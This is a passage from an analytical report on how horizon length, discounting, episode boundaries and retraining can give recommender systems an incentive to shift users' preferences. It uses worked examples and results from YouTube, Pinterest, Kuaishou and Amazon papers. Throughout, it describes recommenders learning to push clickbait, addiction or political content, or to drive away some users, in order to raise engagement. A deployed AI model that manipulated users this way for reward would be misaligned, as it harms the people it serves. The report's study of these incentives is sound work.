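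### Regimes and progressions

At any given horizon, Carroll and colleagues sort each kind of influence into one of three regimes. It is impossible if the system cannot bring it about within the horizon, possible but suboptimal if the system could but would get more reward without it, and optimal if at least one of the best policies uses it. This last condition is slightly weaker than an influence incentive, which requires every best policy to influence the user.

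They call the sequence of regimes as H grows from one to infinity an optimality progression. Several of the examples so far follow different ones:

| Example | Progression as the horizon grows |
|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy content | Suboptimal, then optimal from 3 steps |
| Clickbait, with replanning | Optimal at 1 step, then suboptimal |
| Cooking to politics | Impossible, then suboptimal from 7 steps, then optimal from 18 |
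| One push towards a taste that fades too fast | Suboptimal at every horizon |

Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds of influence to follow the same pattern as the cooking example. Once influence becomes possible, it stays possible as the horizon grows, but it can switch between suboptimal and optimal any number of times.

That rule allows 15 progressions with at most four regimes. Carroll and colleagues present a list of 12 as complete. Their list omits, for example, the progression in which influence is optimal at first, then suboptimal, then optimal again as the horizon grows. This would happen if influence earned 2 more reward than inaction in the first step, 3 less in the second, and 1 more in every step after that. The total reward from influence would then be higher than that from inaction over one step, lower over two, equal over three, and higher over four or more. Lengthening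 the horizon from one step to two would remove the incentive to influence users, but lengthening it to four would bring the incentive back.

They think progressions with more than four regimes are unlikely in practice. This is a judgement about real users, and the mathematics does not rule out longer progressions.

### An incentive that appears and then disappears

Setup 8, an example from Carroll and colleagues, goes through four regimes. The system chooses influence or inaction at the start and must then repeat that choice. Inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, after which the person's preferences have shifted. The reward for influence is then 9 and falls by 1 at every step, eventually becoming negative. A recommender might face similar rewards if it pushed a fad that users first resist, then enjoy, and finally tire of.

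At H = 1 influence is impossible, because the shift takes two steps. At H = 2 it is possible but earns −20, compared with 2 for inaction. For H of at least 2, the total from influence is

−20 + 9 + 8 + … + (12 − H) = −½H² + 23H/2 − 41,

where the falling rewards begin at the third step. Inaction earns H. Influence is ahead when

−½H² + 21H/2 − 41 > 0,

which holds for H between about 5.2 and 15.8. In whole steps, influence is optimal from 6 to 15 and suboptimal from 16 on.

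| H | Influence | Inaction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 | −22 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | +14 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | +4 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | −1 |

The figures here follow the paper's worked example, where the reward after the shift is 11 − s and s is the number of steps already taken. A summary table in the same paper gives the reward as 10 − s, which would make influence strictly better only from 7 to 12 steps.

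An operator who tested this system at horizons of five and 16 steps would find no incentive to influence the user in either test, and might wrongly conclude that every horizon in between was safe.

### The same rewards with a discount factor

Those thresholds come from a hard cutoff at H. A discount factor gives a different answer for the same rewards. Compared with inaction, influence loses 11 in each of the first two steps, then gains 8, 7, 6 and so on. The gain reaches zero at the eleventh step and turns into a growing loss after that. The discounted difference is

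−11(1 + γ) + γ²(8 − 9γ)/(1 − γ)².

Multiplying the discounted difference by (1 − γ)² does not change its sign and gives −11 + 11γ + 19γ² − 20γ³. For γ between 0 and 1, this polynomial peaks at about −0.2, near γ = 0.85. Influence therefore loses at every discount factor, although it wins at ten hard cutoffs. The discounted difference itself is closest to zero near γ = 0.80, where it is about −7.

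| γ | Effective horizon | Difference with discounting | Difference with a hard cutoff at that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −13 | −22 |
| 0.8 | 5 | −7 | −1 |
| 0.875 | 8 | −14.5 | +11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −29 | +14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −220 | −31 |

The objectives with γ = 0.9 and H = 10 both have a nominal horizon of ten steps, but only the H = 10 objective favours influence. Losses after the eleventh step explain most of the gap. At γ = 0.9, the first eleven steps alone would favour influence by 2.4, but the later steps subtract 31.4. Discounting favoured influence in the cooking example because the distant steps there brought gains rather than losses.

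The result depends on two features of the example, the system's inability to stop and the large initial loss. If the system could return to inaction without penalty once the gain had run out, the later losses would disappear and influence would score higher than inaction at γ = 0.9. If influence instead lost 7 rather than 11 in each of the first two steps, it would score higher under discounting only for γ between about 0.79 and 0.82, which are effective horizons of around five steps. With a hard cutoff, it would score higher for any H from 4 to 17.

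Switching between a ten-step episode and γ = 0.9 can therefore create or remove an incentive to influence users. An engineer who makes the switch for convenience might not expect this effect.

### When no horizon is safe

A real recommender can influence its users in many ways at once, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that can use clickbait or encourage addiction. Clickbait works immediately, whereas addiction takes many steps to develop. If the operator lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, the system may learn to encourage addiction, and shortening the horizon again would bring back the clickbait.

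Whether there is a safe range in between depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose that one piece of clickbait gains 0.3 clicks at once and then loses 0.02 clicks at every later step, because the user never fully trusts the feed again. The total loss equals the gain at 16 steps, so clickbait is suboptimal from 17 steps on. Suppose also that habit formation breaks even at 25 steps, as in the earlier worked example. If the two kinds of influence don't affect each other, neither is optimal from 17 to 24 steps.

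Now suppose that users are more forgiving, and clickbait loses only 0.01 clicks per step. Clickbait is then worthwhile for horizons of up to 30 steps, and habit formation for horizons of 26 steps or more. At least one of them is therefore worthwhile at every horizon, and both are from 26 to 30 steps. No value of the discount factor γ rules out both, because clickbait is worthwhile for γ below 0.968 and habit formation for γ above 0.956.

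Even when one user has a safe range of horizons, other users may not share it, because some lose trust slowly while others form habits quickly. A service usually applies one horizon to all its users, so that horizon would have to fall within every user's safe range to remove both incentives.

YouTube's work on longer horizons suggests that they can reduce clickbait but may also give a recommender a reason to change its users. Carroll and colleagues cite Chen's 2019 talk as evidence that YouTube had successfully tested a longer horizon as a way to reduce clickbait. The same year, the New Statesman quoted Chen as saying that a new YouTube algorithm, meant to broaden users' tastes and so increase their time on the site, could "lead the users towards a different state". That change could be as benign as a new interest in jazz, but it could also be manipulation that a myopic recommender would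 have had no incentive to pursue. Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question whether the long-horizon recommenders now in use have discovered harmful forms of influence.

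## How episodes and time steps set the real horizon

A discount factor sets a horizon in steps, so the horizon's length in days depends on how long an engineer makes each step. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps. If a user gets 50 recommendations a day, that is two days when each recommendation is a step, and 100 days when each day is a step.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Step = one recommendation, 50 a day | Step = one session, 5 a day | Step = one day |
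|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 hours | 0.8 days | 4 days |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 hours | 2 days | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 days | 200 days | 1,000 days |

This choice alone can determine whether the feed changes the cooking enthusiast's tastes. Turning her towards politics takes seven days and, by the break-even formula, increases discounted clicks if a click seven days away keeps more than 60% of its weight. With γ = 0.99 per day, it keeps 93%, so the feed turns her towards politics. With γ = 0.99 per video and ten videos a day, seven days are 70 steps, so the click keeps only 49% of its weight and the feed continues to show her cooking videos.

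An engineer who changes the length of a time step also has to change γ to keep the same horizon. If a day contains n recommendations, a discount factor of γ per recommendation equals γⁿ per day. At 50 recommendations a day, 0.99 per recommendation is about 0.61 per day, while 0.99 per day is about 0.9998 per recommendation.

A single γ also gives different users different horizons in calendar time. If each recommendation is a step, 100 steps last 20 days for someone who sees five items a day and less than five hours for someone who sees 500. The horizon in days is therefore longest for the people who use the service least. Whether this exposes them to more influence depends on how tastes change. If a taste forms after a fixed number of items and never fades, only the number of steps matters, so the policy has the same incentive to influence both users. If the taste fades with each day, the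 light user loses more of it between items, so the policy gains less from influencing her.

### Episode length and planning depth

As in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a horizon of H steps can be either the length of an episode or how far ahead a system plans when it replans at every step.

Suppose a feed can either show its usual mix, which earns one click per step, or switch to a craze, which earns three clicks on each of the next two steps and then leaves the user so bored that she never clicks again. Over two steps, the best plan is to switch at once, which earns six clicks. Over ten steps, the best plan is to show the usual mix for eight steps and the craze for the last two, which earns 14 clicks, compared with ten for never switching.

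A feed with ten-step episodes carries out that plan. If the same user comes back for another episode, she is already bored and the feed earns no clicks. A feed that keeps replanning ten steps ahead never starts the craze, because each new plan places the craze eight steps in the future. That feed earns ten clicks in every ten steps for as long as she stays.

When the gain from influence lasts, replanning can increase influence. In the earlier worked example, a push loses 0.2 clicks per step for five steps, gains 0.05 per step from then on, and breaks even at 25 steps. In a 30-step episode, the push yields a net gain only if it starts in the first five steps, while more than 25 remain. If the feed instead replans with a full 30 steps ahead each time, the push yields a net gain whenever the opportunity arises. This feed would influence a user who first becomes open to politics at step 12, while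 a feed planning only to the end of the 30-step episode would not.

To save a craze for the last two steps, a feed also has to predict when the user will close the app, which it can seldom do. If it has no information about the time left, it has to follow one rule throughout the episode, based on how long episodes usually last.

### Rewards after the end of an episode

Many reinforcement learning methods learn from a target for each step, the reward just received plus γV, where V estimates the discounted reward still to come from the next state. At the last step of an episode, the engineer can set V to zero, so that later rewards don't count, or keep the estimate, which carries the value of later episodes over the boundary. If the engineer keeps the estimate, γ rather than the length of the episode limits the horizon.

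With carry-over, the recommender no longer goes for the craze. At γ = 0.9, a user who is still interested at the end of the episode is worth ten further clicks, while a bored user is worth none. At the ninth step, going for the craze therefore adds 3.8 discounted clicks before the episode ends but loses 8.1 after it.

The same change can create an incentive for a slower kind of influence. In the worked example, with γ = 0.99 and sessions of 20 recommendations, the push loses 0.31 discounted clicks if nothing counts after the session. Carry-over adds 4.09 clicks from later sessions, which makes the push worthwhile.

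This works only if V differs between a user whose tastes have shifted and one whose tastes haven't. If the recommender's record of the user doesn't reflect the shift, both get the same estimate and carry-over adds no incentive to influence users.

Many recommenders treat each session as an episode and count no reward after the user exits. A week-long push towards politics then only loses reward, because every episode ends long before the gain arrives. But the recommender can still gain from influence that works within a session, and from clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust shows up the next day and isn't counted.

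When each session is its own episode, the objective also counts a user who stops for dinner the same as one who leaves for good. Suppose one ordering of videos gives a user what she wants after five clicks, and she returns the next evening with a probability of 0.9. Another ordering keeps her searching for eight clicks, and she returns with a probability of 0.4. If a return visit brings ten clicks, the first ordering earns 14 clicks on average over the two evenings and the second earns 12. A session objective counts only the first evening's clicks, so it favours the second ordering. An objective that spans sessions corrects this error, but it also gives the recommender an incentive to pursue the week-long push.

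### Users who leave

The horizon also shortens when users leave permanently. Suppose a user stays for each further step with probability s, whatever the recommender shows her. She is still there k steps later with probability sᵏ, so a click at that step has an expected weight of (γs)ᵏ instead of γᵏ, and the effective discount factor is γs. At γ = 0.99 and s = 0.9, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about nine. The push in the worked example breaks even at a discount factor of 0.956, so at γ = 0.99 it yields a net gain only if s is above 0.966.

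An engineer who chooses γ = 0.99 to represent a 1% chance that a user leaves at each step can easily count departure twice. If the training data include users who left and generated no reward afterwards, the logged rewards already reflect that chance. The recommender then discounts by 0.99 × 0.99 at each step, so its effective horizon is about 50 steps instead of the intended 100.

When departure depends on the recommendations, no fixed s describes it, and a policy can raise its reward by changing who stays. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a service that knows what types of user it has, but not which type any particular user is. A user stays as long as she likes each recommendation and leaves at the first one she dislikes. The service maximizes the expected number of likes. In their example, half the users belong to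 each of two types, and the chances of a like are:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

For a new user, category 2 has an average chance of 0.80 and category 1 only 0.525, so a myopic policy shows category 2. Each like makes it slightly more probable that the user is type 2, so the policy never switches. A user who likes each item with probability p gives p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) likes before leaving. The two policies are therefore worth:

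- Always category 2 (myopic): ½ × 0.79/0.21 + ½ × 0.81/0.19 ≈ 4.01 likes
- Always category 1 (optimal): ½ × 0.95/0.05 + ½ × 0.10/0.90 ≈ 9.55 likes

The gain in this model comes entirely from which users stay, since nobody's tastes change. Under the optimal policy, type 1 users give 19 likes on average instead of 3.8, while type 2 users give 0.11 instead of 4.3. Nine in ten type 2 users leave after the first recommendation. Keinan and Ben-Porat call their objective social welfare because it averages likes over all users, but half the users do much worse under the policy that maximizes it.

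The average like rate rises as some users leave, but the averages alone look like successful influence. Under the optimal policy, users like 52.5% of first recommendations. Those who remain like 87% of second recommendations, and the rate then climbs towards 95%. There is also a break-even horizon, since always showing category 1 earns fewer likes than always showing category 2 over eight recommendations or fewer, but more over nine or more. An analyst with only the averages could conclude that the service had given its users a taste for category 1. To rule that out, the analyst would have to follow the same people over time and see that type 1 users liked 95% of category 1 items from the start.

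The model has no explicit discount factor, but Keinan and Ben-Porat point out that the chance of a like acts as one. When that chance is 0.80, the effective horizon is five recommendations, and when it is 0.95, the horizon is 20. The service therefore affects the horizon when it chooses what to show. Keinan and Ben-Porat also prove that, for suitable probabilities, the optimal policy can beat the myopic one by any factor.

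### Horizons in systems that companies have tested

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an early use of reinforcement learning in a large commercial recommender, YouTube. The system uses REINFORCE, a method that makes a logged recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. It adds up that reward over 4 to 10 hours, which covers the rest of an evening but not the following week. The paper also applies a discount factor to reduce noise in the training signal, but doesn't report its value. The policy was one of many models that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations.

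Their best-known change corrected for showing users a page of videos instead of one. It raised watch time by 0.85% in an A/B test, a live experiment that gives random groups of users different versions. Both versions in each of their experiments used the same reward function, so this did not test a longer horizon. Their gains also can't be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, because each improved version became the control for the next experiment.

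The training method may also have kept the policy from learning long plans within the 4 to 10 hours. The logs came from older recommenders, so Chen and colleagues reweighted each recommendation by how much more or less often the new policy would make it. They did not reweight the later recommendations, because multiplying many such weights makes the estimates extremely noisy. If a push needed five political videos in a row, and the older recommenders followed one political video with another only a tenth of the time, only one first video in 10,000 would be followed by the other four. The logs would then include the initial loss from starting a push but almost none of the gain from finishing it.

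In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) relax this limit for music. They reweight several later recommendations as well as the current one, and estimate that this earns more reward than reweighting the current one alone. Their episode is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, which ends when the listener picks a track herself. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten tracks, or about half an hour of music. They evaluated the system only on logged data and a model of user feedback.

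Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a long horizon. Matveev and colleagues observe that some deployed systems trained on their own current recommendations, such as OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranking model instead of maximizing long-term reward.

The most direct live test of a longer horizon is *RecoMind*, by Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest (2025). They trained a policy for a video feed in which a step is one recommended video and an episode ends when the user exits. They set γ to 0.75, which gives an effective horizon of four videos. The reward was the predicted chance that the user would save the video. The control ranked each video by that prediction alone, ignoring later videos. In an A/B test on 40 million users, the longer horizon increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, and saves by 3.69%.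 Sessions with at least ten interactions rose by 4.71%.

Saves rose less than videos watched, so saves per video fell by about 5%. This suggests that the policy gained saves mostly by getting people to watch more videos, not by making them keener on each one. The simulator used to train the policy had predicted that saves would rise more than videos watched, by 4.8% against 2.9%. It used the existing one-step model to predict users' responses from a fixed profile and their recent history, so the policy could learn to exploit only the effects of earlier videos that this model already captured. Ben Ayed and colleagues leave optimization across sessions to future work.

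A second Pinterest project lengthened the horizon without reinforcement learning, by adding later behaviour to an ordinary ranking model's training labels. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes one label that is a discounted sum of actions such as saves and downloads, up to the end of the session. Each later action counts as one time step, and the paper doesn't report the discount factor γ. On the home feed, a version that counted downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, time spent by 0.10% and weekly active users by 0.1%.

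The video company Kuaishou has tested a horizon that extends across sessions. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) define a step as one interaction between a particular user and a particular author. Their formula applies γ once per interaction, whether the next one comes hours or months later. They list γ = 0.9 for their offline experiments and give no separate value for the live system. At 0.9, the effective horizon is ten interactions, which might take a daily viewer ten days and a monthly viewer ten months.

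Such long gaps make carry-over difficult. Li and colleagues could link only 47% of interactions in the company's logs to the same pair's next one, so they trained a model to predict the next state and estimated later value from its prediction. That model learns from pairs who did meet again, so it may overstate the value of viewers who never return to an author, which would leave out some of the shortening of the horizon that s should produce.

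In an A/B test on live streams, the system raised revenue by 38.64% over the existing ranking model, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.43% to 60.31%. The existing model did not use the new estimates of follows and gifts (payments from viewers to streamers), so the gain combines the effect of a longer horizon with that of new objectives. A version without the next-state predictor raised revenue by 15.21%, but the two confidence intervals overlap. In a separate test on short videos, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

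| System | Step | Reward counts until | γ | Control in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Chen and colleagues | One recommendation | 4–10 hours have passed | Not given | Same reward and horizon |
| Music, Matveev and colleagues | One recommended track | The listener picks a track | 0.9 | No live test |
| Video feed, Ben Ayed and colleagues | One recommended video | The user exits | 0.75 | Same reward, one step |
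| Pinterest home feed, Wang and colleagues | One later action | The session ends | Not given | Ranker without the new label |
| Kuaishou, Li and colleagues | One user–author interaction | No fixed end | 0.9 offline | Existing ranker |

Of these systems, only Kuaishou's could be rewarded for influence that takes a week to work. Its designers are also the most open about aiming to change how users behave. Li and colleagues describe users progressing from clicking on a streamer to following and then paying, and they want the recommender to strengthen users' attachment to streamers. Their revenue result fits that aim, but it could also come from introducing viewers to streamers they would have paid without such influence. The test measured payments, follows and viewing, none of which can distinguish a new attachment from a better match.

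## Retraining greedy recommenders on long-run metrics

A recommender can have a long horizon even if its engineers never use reinforcement learning and only change what its model predicts. Suppose the model predicts a long-run metric for each candidate item, such as how long the session will last, and the system shows the item with the highest prediction. This system is greedy because it makes one choice at a time and never compares sequences of recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that it is not myopic, though many engineers would call it that, if the operator keeps retraining the model on the logs of its own recommendations.

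### Why retraining amounts to planning

In their argument, this greedy system goes through the usual cycle of deployment, logging and retraining. Session length depends on the current recommendation and on everything the system shows afterwards, so the retrained predictor estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from showing item a to a user in state s and then following the policy that produced the logs. This estimation is policy evaluation, and choosing the item with the highest Q in every state is policy improvement. Alternating between them is policy iteration, a standard way to find the best policy for a decision process.

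If the estimates are accurate, no round of retraining can make the policy worse. Showing the item with the highest Q once and then returning to the old policy earns at least as much as following the old policy throughout. Choosing each later item the same way cannot lower the total either, so the new policy, which makes every choice this way, earns at least as much as the old one from every state. A finite process has finitely many fixed policies, so the improvements eventually stop, and the final policy is optimal.

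Carroll and colleagues conclude that the greedy system can converge to the same policy as reinforcement learning. They suggest treating the longest horizon among the system's metrics as its effective horizon. By this rule, a greedy ranker trained to predict 30-day retention has an effective horizon of 30 days.

Carroll and colleagues knew of no earlier publication that made this argument explicitly. But Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, had already described repeated training on long-term labels as a form of policy iteration. They had designed their system to plan ahead, whereas Carroll and colleagues apply the argument to systems that their designers may think don't plan ahead.

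### Was YouTube's 2016 recommender an example?

Carroll and colleagues give the historical example of the YouTube recommender described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). They say the system greedily maximized the watch time of the whole session. If so, retraining would have given it a horizon of one session.

Other evidence suggests its horizon was shorter. Ie and colleagues, who include Covington, cite the 2016 system as an example of a myopic recommender. They also say the YouTube ranker in use in 2019 scored videos by their immediate expected engagement. When YouTube announced its move to watch time, it said it wanted to surface the videos "viewers actually watch", which suggests it measured watch time per video rather than per session.

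The watch time of a single video is an immediate reward, so retraining on it does not lengthen the recommender's horizon. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, argue that the streaming service Tubi should aim for watch time instead of clicks. Such a target lengthens the horizon only if it includes what the user watches after the recommended video.

### A two-state example

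An invented example shows how retraining can lead a recommender to influence its users. A user is in either a natural or a shifted preference state, and the recommender has a usual item and an influencing item. The table gives the expected clicks from each item and the state it leads to.

| | Usual item | Influencing item |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the natural state | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Clicks in the shifted state | 0.5 | 0.6 |
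| State at the next step | Natural | Shifted |

At first the recommender shows everyone the usual item, apart from rare random showings of the influencing item. The label for each recommendation is the number of clicks over L steps, starting with the recommendation itself. Each refit uses only the logs of the latest policy, and the model's records distinguish the two states. With L = 4, the average labels are:

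| State and item | First refit | Second refit | Third refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, usual | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Natural, influencing | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Shifted, usual | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shifted, influencing | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the first set of logs, a user who happens to get the influencing item almost always gets the usual item next, which returns her to the natural state. Influencing her loses 0.2 clicks and gains nothing, so the first retrained model keeps showing the usual item to users in the natural state. But it learns to show the influencing item to the few users who are already in the shifted state, because they click on it more.

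That changes the next set of logs. A natural-state user who is randomly shown the influencing item now keeps getting it, and her label rises to 0.3 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.1. The second retrained model therefore starts influencing natural-state users. The third retrained model makes the same choices as the second, so the process has converged. Users now click 0.6 times per step instead of 0.5.

For any L, the influencing item's advantage for natural-state users at the second refit is 0.1L − 0.3. This advantage is positive if L is at least 4, which matches the break-even formula. With L = 1, the influencing item is 0.2 clicks behind at every refit, so the recommender never starts influencing natural-state users. The recommender still keeps shifted users shifted, which can contribute to preference drift without any planning.

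Similarly, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* points out that recommending a new podcast may be highly valuable only if the recommender suggests it again later.

If the shift requires several influencing items in a row, retraining builds the plan backwards from the shifted state. The model from the first refit keeps shifted users shifted. The second model also completes the shift for users who need one more item, and the third does the same for users who need two. If a shift takes five items, the model therefore starts shifting natural-state users at the sixth refit, as long as the label covers a long enough period and the logs contain users at every stage.

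### When the longest metric gives the wrong horizon

The weight given to a long-run metric matters as well as its length. Suppose a ranker adds its prediction of the next click to one-tenth of its prediction for L steps. In the example, influence then starts only if L is at least 24, rather than at least 4. A ranker that gives retention a small weight may therefore behave like one with a much shorter horizon.

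A recommender can also keep influencing users after the operator shortens its label. Suppose it already influences everyone, and the label is cut from four steps to two. If a natural-state user gets the usual item first, she clicks 0.5 times, then gets the influencing item and clicks 0.3 times, for a total of 0.8. If she gets the influencing item at once, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. The retrained model therefore continues to influence her, although the original recommender would not have started doing so with a two-step label.

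This happens because each label stops after L steps, while the recommender keeps following the same rule. Strictly speaking, the policy iteration argument applies to a discounted return without a cut-off, or to a return that runs to a fixed end point if the policy can depend on the time remaining. With discounted labels, the example has a single threshold, γ = 2/3, whether the recommender starts by influencing everyone or nobody. An operator who wants to undo influence by shortening a fixed-length label might have to restart from a policy that doesn't influence users, or cut the label to one step.

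### Immediate, observed and bootstrapped targets

The effect of retraining depends on the training target. If the target is the immediate reward, each refit only updates the prediction of the user's next response. The recommender's choices may change as users change, but refitting never adds rewards from later steps to the target.

If the target is the **observed long-run return**, each refit evaluates the policy that generated the latest logs, and deploying the new model makes one policy improvement. The label covers the whole horizon from the start, but the policy that determines what happens after the current recommendation improves from one refit to the next.

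A **bootstrapped value** is the target described earlier, the reward just received plus γV. If V starts at zero and each refit updates the previous model's estimates once, the first refit estimates only immediate rewards. The second adds the rewards one step later, and after n refits the estimates cover n steps of reward.

| Target in the two-state example | First refit that influences natural-state users |
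|---|---|
| Immediate reward | Never |
| Observed return over four or more steps | Second |
| Bootstrapped value, γ = 0.9 | Fourth |
| Bootstrapped value, γ = 0.7 | Seventh |

Engineers can also update bootstrapped values many times within one training run. Ie and colleagues calculate the labels with a second network, which starts at zero and periodically receives a copy of the main network's weights. Each copy can extend the look-ahead by a step without a new deployment.

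The log still limits what the model can learn under SARSA, where the next-step estimate is for the items that the old policy showed. SARSA converges to the long-run value of the old policy, so one training run supports only one policy improvement. In the two-state example, the policy from the first run would leave natural-state users alone, however many copies the engineers made. Q-learning instead assumes that the system will choose the best available item at the next step. It could learn the influencing policy from the first log alone, if that log contained enough exploration.

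In Ie and colleagues' simulation, one step of SARSA improvement achieved most of the gain that the best version of Q-learning did. With the same greedy method of assembling a page of items, the myopic system produced 166.3 units of engagement per user session, compared with 172.1 for SARSA and 172.9 for Q-learning. The best version of Q-learning, which used a more exact method of assembling pages, produced 174.6.

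Ie and colleagues also tested SARSA on YouTube for three weeks against a production model that optimized immediate engagement. Engagement was consistently and significantly higher with SARSA. They discounted by elapsed time instead of by the number of visits, so frequent and occasional visitors had the same horizon in days. They report neither the discount factor nor the time scale, so the length of that horizon is unknown.

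In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's researchers describe making a single improvement of this kind in an advertising system. They used bootstrapped targets to favour recommendations with higher long-term engagement. One improvement can already exploit long-run effects that persist under the old policy, but it misses influence that raises engagement only if later recommendations also change.

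### Short Horizon Policy Improvement

Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, combine observed returns with an estimate of later value. Their motivating example is an online shop that can make two recommendations per visit. It can show functional products, which meet the customer's immediate need, or attractive products, which advertise the rest of its stock. Functional products produce a sale in every session, but customers who see nothing else come back less often.

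Their method, Short Horizon Policy Improvement, treats a session as a short episode and adds a bonus at the end. The bonus is the estimated long-run value of the user's state under the existing policy, μ. The score for a recommendation is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏVμ(xₖ) − Vμ(x₀).

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, x₀ is the user's state now, xₖ is her state k steps later, and Vμ is the estimated value under the old policy. The new policy chooses the items between the current recommendation and step k, and the bonus assumes that the old policy takes over after that.

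Setting k = 1 gives an ordinary one-step policy improvement. Setting the bonus to zero gives reinforcement learning within a session, and doing both leaves only the immediate reward. An engineer can therefore lengthen the horizon by raising k or by including a bonus.

In the two-state example, the bonus initially has no effect on influence, because the old policy earns 0.5 clicks per step from users in either state. With little discounting, influence starts at this stage only if k is at least 4. Once the deployed policy keeps shifted users in the shifted state, a new estimate of the bonus favours that state, and k = 1 is enough for influence to start. Mazoure and colleagues make this re-estimation an optional step in the online version of their algorithm.

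They tested the offline version, which learns from a fixed log, on four tasks. One used 120,000 interactions from 10,000 users of a live recommender over three weeks. They fitted a simulator to these data and scored policies by a measure of whether users would renew a subscription:

| Method | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Short Horizon Policy Improvement | −0.29 ± 0.21 |
| Existing policy | −0.69 ± 0.30 |
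| Standard offline reinforcement learning | −1.02 ± 0.29 |
| Greedy method using immediate rewards | −1.53 ± 0.03 |

Only the new method had a higher average than the existing policy, although the reported ranges overlap. A second task used RecoGym, a shopping simulator, with an added long-term reward that depended on all the products a user had clicked so far. The new method scored 0.33 when Mazoure and colleagues trained it on that reward and 0.02 when they trained it on clicks. Another method, which ignored everything after the current step, scored 0.25 on the long-term reward and 0.11 on clicks. Each score has an uncertainty of at least 0.15, so the results don't clearly show which method is better.

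An artificial recommendation task showed why a moderate k can help. Looking a few steps ahead before adding the bonus earned an average of 8,411, compared with 8,097 for a one-step improvement. Estimates of the new policy's return over the full horizon were so unreliable that using them earned only 1,499 on average, with a spread of about 8,000. In the remaining task, a simulation of HIV treatment, the method learned better from random past decisions than from nearly optimal ones, which contain less exploration.

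Mazoure and colleagues assume that users' preferences are stable and leave changing preferences to future work. Their results therefore show that the method can raise long-run rewards, but not that it finds ways to shift preferences.

### How the retraining interval changes the result

With complete labels, the retraining interval mainly determines how fast the recommender converges. In the two-state example, a recommender trained on observed returns starts influencing natural-state users one interval, such as a day or a week, after the first refit. This delay can't be shorter than the period the label covers. If the label covers 60 days, the operator must wait 60 days after deploying the first retrained model to get complete labels for its recommendations.

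*Progressive Horizon Learning* (Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues) describes the same problem at Amazon, where some long-term metrics take several months to mature. An operator who doesn't want to wait can train on incomplete labels as if they were final, which shortens the horizon, or use a model to estimate the missing part, which makes the target partly bootstrapped.

Suppose the intended label covers ten daily steps, but the operator trains only on data since the last refit. With daily retraining, every label contains a single day's clicks, so the recommender has the same horizon as one trained on immediate rewards. With retraining every four days, the labels cover 2.5 days on average, and the influencing item still scores lower for natural-state users. With weekly retraining, they cover four days on average, which is enough for the recommender to start influencing users. An operator who retrains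 more often to follow users' tastes could therefore remove an incentive to change them. If the operator kept the older logs and completed their labels later, the incentive could return.

Old logs slow the process because the later recommendations in them came from earlier policies. In *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, Liang and Vlassis (2022) use the term "policy mismatch" for the general problem of training a new policy on data from an older one. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the data, but Liang and Vlassis point to practical limits of reweighting and propose local improvements to the policy instead.

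Without a correction, the recommender in the two-state example shows natural-state users the influencing item only if the share of logs from the first retrained model exceeds 2/(L − 1), which is two-thirds at L = 4. With weekly retraining and a 13-week training window, this takes nine weeks of new logs. If the recommender trains on all past data and the original policy ran for a year, it takes more than two years. A longer label shortens the delay because it includes more of the later gain. At L = 30, one new week in the 13-week window is enough if the steps are short enough for that week's labels to be complete.

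### Estimation error and missing exploration

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the predicted values could prevent convergence. Long labels can make those errors worse. In the two-state example, the first refit has to pick up the 0.1 extra clicks that the influencing item earns from shifted users. If a step yields at most one click, the standard deviation of the label is about one click at L = 4 and five clicks at L = 100, while the difference stays at 0.1.

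For that difference to be twice its standard error, the logs must contain about 400 relevant showings at L = 4 and 10,000 at L = 100. A relevant showing occurs only when the recommender picks the influencing item at random twice in a row. With 1% exploration, that happens once in 10,000 recommendations, so the operator needs 4 million recommendations for the short label and 100 million for the long one. YouTube has about a billion users and could log either number quickly, but a small service might never log enough.

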